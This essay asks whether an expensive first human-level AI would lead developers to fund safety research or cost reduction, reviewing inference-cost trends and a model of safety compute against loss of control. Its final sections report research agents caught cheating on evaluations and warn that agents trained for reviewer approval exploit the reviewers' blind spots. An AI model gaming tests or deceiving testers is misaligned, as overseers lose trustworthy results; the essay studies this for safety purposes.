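# Cost Reduction or Safety Research: What a Developer Would Do with an Expensive First Human-Level AI

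## A human-level system that costs more than the people it could replace

An AI system is human-level at a job when it does that job as well as a skilled person. On the trends that held until about 2024, the first such system would probably have cost far less to run than the person's wage, giving employers a strong reason to adopt it immediately. Since then, developers have relied more on letting models reason for longer to improve performance, which makes each task more expensive. The first human-level system could therefore cost more than the people it could replace.

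Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, saw some hope in this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). He argued that people could study a system too expensive for wide use, and show it to governments, before it changed the economy. But a developer with rivals close behind might instead put its computing power and staff into making the system cheap enough to sell.

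### What a developer pays once, and what someone pays at every use

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and work through problems. Running the finished model to produce text in response to a request is called inference. Training compute is the computing power used in the two building stages, and inference compute is the computing power used to run the model.

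In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord compares training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then gets to do a job. An employee with only ten minutes to write a client's report puts down whatever comes to mind, but with a hundred minutes can draft it, criticise the draft and rewrite it. Reasoning models do much the same, in a long stretch of working that the user mostly never sees. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with inference compute.

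Schooling and working hours both improve the report, but the bills fall differently. The appendix to the Forethought essay has the arithmetic. Over a model's whole life the compute comes to roughly

C ≈ N·D + P + d·N·I

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that store what the model has learned), D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the pre-training text, P the compute for post-training, d the number of times anyone uses the model, and I the number of tokens it produces each time. N stands in both the first and the last term, because a bigger model also costs more to run. That is why a developer pays for gains from training largely once, and not entirely once. The standard way to use ten times more pre-training compute is to raise N and D by the same factor, a little over three, so every later use costs about three times as much. A tenfold increase in I leaves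 the training bill alone and makes every use cost ten times as much.

Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference helps about as much as five times more pre-training. A model would then have to produce about 27 times as many tokens per task to match a tenfold increase in pre-training by inference alone. The better-trained model would itself cost three times as much to run, so each use of the model that relies on extra inference would be eight or nine times as expensive as using the better-trained one. Ord rounds this to ten in the interview. The rule is rough, and he warns against relying on it. Extra inference helps most where a task has many steps or an answer that can be checked, and the gains often flatten out after a few orders of magnitude.

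### Ord's argument

Ord starts from press reports of late 2024 that models much larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had brought only modest gains. If further gains had come from training, a human-level system would have been cheap to run from the start. Its developer could have deployed it at a large profit and spent that profit on chips to run more copies, which would have earned still more. If the gains come from inference instead, each further tenfold increase in compute may multiply the running cost by up to ten. That weakens this cycle of reinvestment, and if the system costs more to run than the wage of the person it could replace, the cycle does not start. For a while the system works but loses money on ordinary jobs. During that time researchers could study it for safety, and its developer could demonstrate it to the world's leaders.

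Heavy inference needs limit the supply of copies as well as raising their price. After training a model, a developer can run it on the same chips, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated that they would run "millions" of copies. If each copy needs a hundred times more inference, the chips can run only one per cent as many, so even a buyer willing to pay the price would find few copies to hire.

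Ord gave 80,000 Hours a numerical example of the argument. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took something like a hundredfold increase in compute. If a system with transformative effects is two more such steps away, and inference has to supply all of the increase, then work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs onto a system that cost ten cents an hour, but one that cost $10,000 an hour might change very little at first. The rule of thumb above puts the cost gap nearer five thousandfold, and the point still holds. But the same rule requires about half a million times more inference on each task, far beyond where the gains usually flatten, so the $10,000 figure is useful as an illustration but is a poor forecast.

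Ord does not expect the price to stay there. As it fell to $5,000, to $2,000 and to $1,000, new groups of buyers would come in at each step, and society would meet the technology gradually rather than all at once on release. Some uses would justify even an extreme price. At $1 million an hour, for example, Ord suggests that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence before the United Nations General Assembly might be worth the $6 million. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that anyone willing to pay could examine today what motivates a system that will be cheap in three or four years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra users do not spread the cost of inference as they spread the cost of training, but expects that cost to fall fast, which would make the expensive period short.

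*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written that October for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, gives a more careful version of the argument. Its central claim is still tentative, as it was in the first version. Inference costs "may even create an initial period" in which human-level systems cost more than equivalent labour. Ord softens the claims around it. In February he wrote that inference scaling was "breaking" the rules that single out models by their training compute, and in October he says that it complicates them. He also adds a qualification that matters for safety, which is that a high price limits how many people can use a system but does not prevent all use. Someone who wants very high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, can afford a price that would rule out mass use. In the interview, his greatest worry of this sort was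 that a developer or a government would privately use a million times the usual amount of inference on something important to itself.

Everything so far also assumes that the additional inference happens when customers use the model. Ord discusses an alternative at length, in which a developer has a model reason extensively inside the laboratory, collects the answers, and trains a new model to reach them without the reasoning. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. By the end of training, the program had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone, with no search, still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. If the method carried over to language models, which Ord thought was not at all clear, developers could get similar performance from a model that is cheaper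 to run, and the interval would shrink. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says he expects companies to go on scaling pre-training, post-training and inference together. A system that reaches human level purely by thinking longer is thus the extreme case, and real systems should rely less on longer thinking.

### Human-level at which job?

AI systems are already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so there will be no single day on which AI becomes human-level. Ord therefore asks, for any particular job, whether the first system that does it better than people costs more or less than the wages for that job.

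A human-level system for a job does it as well as a skilled person. Price parity is when running the system costs the same as paying a person to do the job. The expensive period is the time between the first human-level system for the job and price parity. This period is specific to each job, and some jobs never have one because the first human-level system costs less than a worker from the start. A system that costs $50 an hour would still be in its expensive period for work that pays $20 an hour and well past it for work that pays $120.

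Even within one occupation, whether a model costs more than a person depends on the task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to calculate what several models cost for each hour of human software engineering they replaced. The human engineer cost $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take an hour and a half, and failed half of them. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had only estimated their prices. The amounts are less reliable than the overall pattern, in which a model can be much cheaper than a person on short tasks but cost as much or more near the limit of its ability.

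METR (2026) has since proposed a measure close to price parity, the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget at which a person becomes better value than an AI agent, a model that carries out a task on its own over many steps. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where a one per cent improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Agents were better value below their horizons, but above them they largely stopped improving while people would have carried on, so spending more on agents did not buy human-level work on this problem. This differs from an expensive period, in which human-level performance is available to anyone who can pay for it. Newer models may do better, since METR tested nothing later than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's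 *METR introduces a new metric*.

A system can also match people on test tasks without being able to do their jobs. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that the people it compares models with are closer to new hires than to experienced employees, and that most real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

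### The objection

Ord concludes that expensive systems "could be available" for safety research. The objection is that having time for this research doesn't guarantee that anyone would use it that way. Wiblin says explicitly that one could study these models if one were willing to spend the money. At $10,000 an hour, a thousand hours of testing would cost $10 million, and the chips running the tests would be unavailable to customers during that time. Ord himself told 80,000 Hours that he had seen evidence that developers will cut corners to win their races.

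A developer in an expensive period has a limited stock of chips and skilled staff, and four uses for them:

- serving the customers who will pay the high price;
- capability research, which is work meant to make models able to do more;
- safety research, which is work meant to make them less likely to cause harm, and includes testing them, studying their inner workings and keeping their aims in line with people's;
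- cost reduction, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, for example by training a smaller model to copy a larger one.

The compute share of each of these four uses is the fraction of the developer's compute that goes to it. Some work serves two uses at once, but chip time spent on one is mostly unavailable to the other three. Cost reduction is especially attractive because it ends the expensive period and opens the mass market. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that a shortage of compute may lead AI companies to work harder on serving their models efficiently. Scarcity could also favour safety research, if chips and staff had few profitable uses while the system remained too expensive to sell. The objection requires only that most of the extra time and compute go to uses other than safety research.

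### The premise in late 2026

At the end of 2026, frontier models are ordinary commercial products, and their makers sell costlier and cheaper tiers side by side. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of those prices. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.10 and $0.50. Whether any of these systems is human-level in general remains in dispute. OpenAI's president said in September that GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with the breadth of human ability. Experts disagreed, according to the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is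 here. Experts disagree* (2026). Ethan Mollick's answer, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is "almost", and his definition covers only intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. In narrower fields, AI may already have reached human level without a significant period of being expensive. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI and so is not a neutral judge, claiming that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses the best human minds in some domains. So no one has yet seen what a developer does with a generally human-level system that costs more than the people it could replace. The evidence is indirect, and the closest is how companies have treated models that were merely expensive for their time.

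## How the price falls and how long the expensive period lasts

The expensive period lasts longer if the first human-level system's price starts further above the human wage or falls more slowly. Several methods lower the price at the same time. A developer has to carry out some of them itself, while others come from outside, however it uses its own chips and staff.

### Five ways to do the same work for less

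The cost of running a model on a task is the number of tokens it produces, times the computation per token, times the price per unit of computation. Savings on these three factors multiply, so halving two of them cuts the cost to a quarter.

Distillation reduces the computation needed for each token by replacing a large model with one that has fewer parameters. The developer has the large model work through many problems, keeps the reasoning that led to good answers, and trains the smaller model to reproduce it. Imitating a worked solution is easier than finding one, so the smaller model can reach a level of ability it probably would not have reached by attempting the problems on its own.

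Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision, also makes each token cheaper. Developers have commonly used 16 bits of memory for each parameter, and rounding to 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory needed to a half or a quarter. This saves time because a chip has to read the parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* names both quantisation and distillation as causes of the recent fall in prices. Rounding also introduces small errors, so the developer has to check that the model still does its job, and there is little left to remove below 4 bits.

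A developer can reduce the number of tokens a model uses by training it to reason more briefly. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for correct answers and can also give long answers a smaller reward. Epoch AI credits Anthropic with a large cut of this kind between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell about eightfold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

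Better serving software gets more text out of the same model and chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This saves time because checking several tokens at once takes the large model little longer than writing one. Paged attention saves memory, which the chip needs to hold a record of all the earlier text while a model writes. Older software reserved enough for the longest possible answer, but paged attention allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, so one chip can serve more users at once.

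Newer chips lower the price of computation. This is the only saving that a shortage can temporarily reverse. Epoch AI warns that if demand for compute keeps outpacing supply, access to the most capable models will become more expensive.

### What arrives from outside

A developer buys or rents its chips, and chipmakers improve them whether or not the developer is working to reduce costs. Researchers have published speculative decoding, paged attention and many similar methods, which any developer can adopt. Adopting them takes engineers' time but only a small part of the developer's compute.

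Only the developer can do the distillation and training for shorter reasoning, because outsiders do not have the model. The developer has to generate the reasoning, train on it and test the result, all on its own chips. Quantisation depends partly on outside work, since the recipes are public, but only the developer can apply them to its own model. If the developer gave all its spare chips and staff to safety research, its costs would therefore still fall, though more slowly.

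### The formula

Let P be the system's starting price per hour, w the wage for the job, and f the factor by which the price falls each year. After t years the price is P / f^t. Price parity comes when this equals w, which means that f^T = P / w, and so

T = log(P / w) / log(f)

where T is the length of the expensive period in years. Ord's example of $10,000 an hour, set against a skilled wage of $100, makes P / w equal to 100. If the price falls tenfold a year, it reaches $1,000 after one year and $100 after two.

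| Yearly fall in price | Starting at $10,000 an hour | Starting at $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 34 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 14 months | 7 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large errors in its inputs change the answer only moderately. If the price falls tenfold each year, assuming a starting price of $10,000 when it was really $5,000 would overstate the period by less than four months. The wage matters in the same way. At that rate, a system that reaches parity with a $100 job needs another eight months to reach it with a $20 job.

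P may also be below w from the start, and some evidence suggests this. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements*, took tasks of about the length that each model completes half the time, and compared the cost of the model's successful attempts with the cost of a person. The median ratio of model cost to human cost stayed well below 1 and did not rise from model to model. This comparison omits failed attempts, which a buyer also pays for, but at a 50% success rate, including them would only about double the cost. Ord's hourly figures for OpenAI's models were much higher, though he suspected they were inflated. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* gives two reasons why the cost of using a model might grow. Either the model is doing jobs that would also have taken a person longer, or it costs more relative to the person. Only the second reason increases P / w.

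### Why the measured rates disagree

Published estimates of f range from below 2 to more than 3,000, partly because they measure different things and partly because analysts fit the trend differently.

Some of the highest estimates of how fast the price falls come from prices per token. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes the result as a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rate of decline ranged from 9 to 900 times, depending on the score chosen. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* cites Epoch for a single figure of 50 times a year, rising to 200 after January 2024. A price per token leaves out how many tokens the model uses, and reasoning models use a great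 many. Epoch AI conceded in February 2026 that, for that reason, its earlier work was poor evidence on this question.

How an analyst fits the trend can affect the estimate as much as the data does. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports three fits to the same scores on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. The fits give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, which mean that costs fall by a factor of about 30, 370 and 3,200 per year, respectively.

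In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell with performance held constant. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, and they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On science and mathematics questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025, and a much smaller sample of software tasks gave a similar average. They attributed the difference between their figure and Epoch's to counting tokens, studying a later period that followed the technology's initial rapid savings, and using nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. When they included the models they had left out, the estimated rate dropped by almost half.

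In a later, similar study for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, using data from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI reports that this cost fell by a factor of 13 a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the average fall was 47 per cent a quarter, but it was 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance was new (a factor of about 75 a year) and 32 per cent two years later (a little under 5). If the decline slowed evenly between those rates over the two years, a system starting at $10,000 an hour would reach $100 in about 16 months, compared with 21 or 22 months at a steady factor of 13 a year.

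Part of that fast early fall may come from shrinking profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Emberson and Roodman's suggestion, which they did not test, that developers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. If that is right, the price can drop quickly while the cost of running the system drops more slowly, and a developer whose costs exceed the human wage cannot match that wage by giving up its margin.

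*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token fell far more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. At that pace, a hundredfold gap would take nine years to close. Zhu matched posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and measured how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market, whereas the other studies track the lowest price. This explains only part of the difference, because the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability still fell only 37 per cent a year, and the lowest among those above the top quartile fell 57 per cent.

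Zhu's August version also included a result for the price per completed task, which would be a closer match to the cost of a job. Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they cannot show whether the 13-fold figure is right.

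The best measure for estimating how long the expensive period lasts is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, counting every token. That cost falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, so a hundredfold gap would close in roughly two to three years, perhaps sooner if new capabilities get cheaper as quickly as Epoch's data suggest. But all of these figures come from benchmarks, and small distilled models score better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. AI may therefore reach parity on a job some time after it does on the most similar benchmark.

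### Epoch's reply to Ord

Ord argued that the cost of the best AI agents may be rising exponentially. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that every model in his calculation was among the best available at its release. Such a comparison cannot show how much cheaper the same work becomes afterwards. Epoch gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, the fastest rate in Epoch's range, the work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold a year, the slowest rate, the work would cost $2,000 after two years.

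The two trends are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues found both in the same data. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of running the newest models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Once a system can do a particular job, Epoch's trend determines how long that job stays expensive. Ord's trend bears on the starting price of the next job. A developer could therefore bring one job to cost parity just as its newest system becomes able to do a harder one at a high price.

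### If the developer stops working on costs

Suppose the developer's own work accounts for a share s of the yearly fall in price, measured in logarithms. If the developer stops that work, the price falls by a factor of f^(1−s) a year instead of f, and the expensive period grows from T to T / (1 − s).

Suppose the system's price falls tenfold a year, and the developer's own work accounts for 40 per cent of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The developer's work then makes the system about 2.5 times cheaper each year, and outside progress makes it about 4 times cheaper. If the developer stopped this work, the $10,000 system would take 40 months to reach parity at $100 instead of 24. If it doubled its contribution on the same scale, the price would fall about 25-fold a year and reach parity in 17 months, nearly two years sooner than if it stopped.

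The 40 per cent is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who split the fall in prices into the effects of algorithms, hardware and competition. To estimate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so many companies can offer the same model, which keeps margins thin. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is around half of a tenfold fall and two-thirds of a fivefold one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year.

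"Algorithms" in this sense include distillation and better training data. The estimate covers the work of every developer whose models were on the market, so one company's share must be smaller. If that share were 20 per cent and the company stopped this work, the 24 months would stretch to 30. But the only developer with a human-level system cannot wait for others to distil it and has no competitor to force down its margin, so more of the price fall than usual would depend on its own choices. This would last only until a rival offered the same ability for less, and how soon that happened would depend on how far behind the rivals were.

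Zhu's data give another reason to think that someone's deliberate work matters a great deal. Models that stayed on sale fell in price by only about 7 per cent a year, even though chips and serving software were improving for everyone. Almost all of the decline came when new models entered the market, and two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of it. From January to July 2026 there was no decline at all. These are list prices, not costs, and sellers may have kept the savings on older models. Still, prices fell mostly in steps rather than along the formula's smooth curve. An expensive period would probably end on the day somebody released a cheaper model, and customters might see little change before then.

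### A floor above the wage

The formula also assumes that the price keeps falling until it reaches the wage. Ord warned 80,000 Hours that reductions in cost will eventually "hit a floor", and that no one knows where it is. The price could stop falling while a system was still too expensive for almost every task, and lowering it further might then take a different kind of breakthrough. Wiblin replied that human brains use far less energy than these models, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Ord agreed, but he thought the inefficiency might be inherent in the whole approach behind large language models, in which case refining existing models would not remove it.

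Epoch AI is more optimistic about the trend but says it might slow, because a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a strong general agent, however good the distillation. Heavily distilled models already seem more brittle than larger ones. Emberson and Roodman's figures show no floor so far, since even two-year-old capabilities were getting almost five times cheaper each year. But the figures cover only three years and include no system that can do a whole job at human level.

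A floor on the price would matter most for systems that start far above the human wage. If efficiency gains ended after a twentyfold reduction, a system that began at $1,000 an hour would have fallen below $100. If the price fell tenfold each year, a system that began at $10,000 would reach its floor of $500 after about 16 months and stay in its expensive period for every job that pays less than that.

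## Why scarcity might lead to more safety research

Ord hoped that people would use the expensive period to study the system, and there are four arguments for expecting this. The system earns little while few customers can afford it, so the developer would lose little revenue by letting researchers use it. Few copies can run, which limits the harm they can do in the meantime. A demonstration might persuade governments to act. And a developer may have to solve safety problems before it can release the system at all.

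### What else the chips could earn

Suppose a developer has rented enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a system, at $10,000 an hour per copy, but finds buyers for only 100. It pays rent on the remaining chips whether or not it uses them. If they would otherwise sit idle, letting safety researchers use them adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, even though an hour of testing with one copy is nominally a $10,000 expense.

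But those chips can also run older, cheaper models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, discusses Anthropic's position. In its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position can move its chips to last year's model. If the older model would bring in $12,000 an hour on those chips, then an hour of safety testing on them costs $12,000 in lost revenue, however few people buy the new system. Anthropic also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and research is close to free only on chips like that.

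Idle chips are also just as available to capability researchers and engineers working on cost as to safety researchers. Gan cites Anthropic's rough estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If the developer in the example divided its spare chips in that proportion, safety research would get 54 of the 900 copies.

### Why safety compute does most good early

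Gan mainly asks where extra safety compute should come from, and when. In the model's reference case, which Gan calls full speed, a lab gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The lab starts with AI that has reached a milestone called Automated Coder and finishes 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

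Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety and σ is the knowledge that a month of work adds at the 5 per cent share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The hazard, or chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

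λ = (h + k · u) · e^(−S)

where h is the danger from a month of having a model at that level of capability, k is the danger from each further gain in capability, and u is the pace of those gains. The last factor multiplies everything else, so a piece of knowledge lowers all later danger in the same proportion. In the main case, σ is 0.086, which means that eight months of work at the 5 per cent share adds enough knowledge to halve the hazard.

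A regulator then chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, with a cap on the service that customers lose and a limit of 12 months on the delay to any capability. Gan shows that if σ is constant, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute changes over time at the rate

−2λ/A − G + 2r − μ · u

where A is the hazard still to come, G the growth rate of compute, r the discount rate, and μ · u the rate at which better models make customer compute more valuable. Only discounting pushes the ratio up. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against 17 more months of danger, and knowledge gained in the last month protects against almost none. Customers also lose least at the start, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. With compute doubling every six months, the ratio falls by at least 10 per cent a month as long as neither share is at a limit.

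The table shows how much timing matters in the main case. Capability research keeps half of the compute throughout, and safety research and customers share the other half. Customers lose the same total amount of service under each of the three plans with extra safety compute, about two months' worth at the average level.

| Share of compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
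| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gains, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51% |

If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the stepped plan lowers it to 14 per cent. In both cases the total hazard falls by nearly half.

The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and these percentages are not estimates of the real danger. Gan chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75 per cent to 40, a figure also based on the group's judgments. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. With σ at a quarter of its main value and the underlying dangers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98 per cent, and holding safety's share at 14.5 per cent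 lowers it only to 97.

Gan's model has no prices, so applying it to a period when the new system is expensive is an inference that Gan does not make. Compute spent on selling the system would bring in little at first and more as the price fell, which should strengthen the case for doing safety work early. But the model also leaves out cost reduction, which is worth more the earlier it happens because it lets mass sales begin sooner. In the model, a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe chooses the shares, and the lab has no aims of its own. Gan's result therefore gives a developer a reason to put compute into safety early, but it is not evidence that a developer would do so.

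Gan also compares taking the extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Slowing capability research delays the finished system, which hurts customers most if the lab could serve them with the chips freed when development ends. In the main case, capability research is the better source if customers could use less than about 64 per cent of the compute once development is finished. If few people could afford the finished system, demand might well be below that level, unless the lab used the chips to run older models. With demand that low, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, which a developer with close rivals would be most reluctant to cut.

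### Few copies, and more time with them

When few copies are running, harms that require many copies, such as the sudden replacement of a whole occupation, become less likely. Theft also becomes less attractive. Ord points out in an essay for Forethought that a thief who stole the model's parameters would still have to pay to run it, and that running it at the scale on which people use leading models would cost far more than the thief saved on training.

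Having few copies does less to prevent harms that need only one. Ord's example was a buyer who wants a biological weapon, but a system that its developer has misjudged could also do damage inside the laboratory before it has any customers. Scarcity could plausibly lower what Gan calls h, the danger from having the model in use, but it does nothing about k, the danger of training a more capable model. Gan assumes that each accounts for half of the hazard at full speed, in which case half would remain even if scarcity removed all of the danger from use. This applies Gan's model loosely, because h in that model depends on how capable the system is and not on how many copies run.

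Extra time also doesn't make anyone safer unless researchers learn something from it. Gan proves that if safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the total hazard, because the lab would spend more months at each level of danger. The shortage limits safety research too, because it leaves fewer copies to test or to use for safety work.

### What a demonstration would persuade governments to do

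A demonstration costs the least of these uses because it takes only a few hours. A working system is also harder to dismiss than a forecast. Officials who had watched the system do a skilled person's job might pass laws before the price fell, while they still had a year or two to prepare.

They might also decide to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the view that a country should build AGI before its rivals do, and argue against it. That view rests on four assumptions:

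- AGI is feasible soon;
- whoever controls it could dominate everyone else;
- a nation's security depends on who that is;
- some rival is racing, or soon will be.

A successful demonstration would largely prove the first and make the second more believable. A leader who already accepted the other two would then have a reason to race. In 2024, a US government commission on China advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that states might go to war to stop an adversary from getting AGI first, if they thought it would give that adversary a decisive advantage.

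Officials' response therefore depends heavily on what they see the system do. Designing a weapon or winning a negotiation would show them that it is powerful, while deceiving its testers would be evidence that its owner may not control it, which gives a government less reason to want it quickly. But an official who hears that the system costs $10,000 an hour may conclude that the problem can wait.

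### Safety problems that hold up a release

A developer that cannot sell a system until it is safe enough has a commercial reason to work on safety. This argument, unlike the other three, does not depend on goodwill or spare capacity. Gan notes that Anthropic, according to its S-1, has delayed releases and limited initial access to models so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities.

The strength of this incentive depends on what else is delaying the release. Suppose cost reduction will take 24 months and fixing the safety problems will take nine. If both can happen at the same time, the mass market opens after 24 months however fast the safety work goes, so the developer could leave that work until month 15 without losing sales. If the safety problems would take 30 months instead, every month saved on them would bring in an extra month of revenue. A long period of high costs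 therefore gives safety researchers more time but makes their work less urgent to the company, and Gan's model suggests that late safety work is the least valuable.

Also, a safety problem can block a release only if someone notices it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a safety assessment can look convincing and still be badly wrong. A company waiting to release a product needs an assessment that satisfies its own decision-makers, which gives it a reason to work on the failures that tests detect but little reason to work on the rest.

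### What AI labour can already do

An expensive human-level system could do research as well as be studied. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, was about AI agents working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that are smarter than the people checking them. In a larger study published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

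For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any outcome. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data.

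The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved scores on another benchmark the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20 per cent for six researchers' methods.

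Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training.

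An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, not counting the chips for the training runs. Ten such projects would cost about as much as one hour of a system priced at $10,000 an hour. This weakens the link between scarcity and safety research, because a developer can already do this kind of work with cheap models. It needs the expensive system only to study that system or to do research that weaker models cannot do.

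Much of the hardest research is of that kind. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which was easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about questions on which human judgement is unreliable, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use. An agent trained to win its reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers miss.

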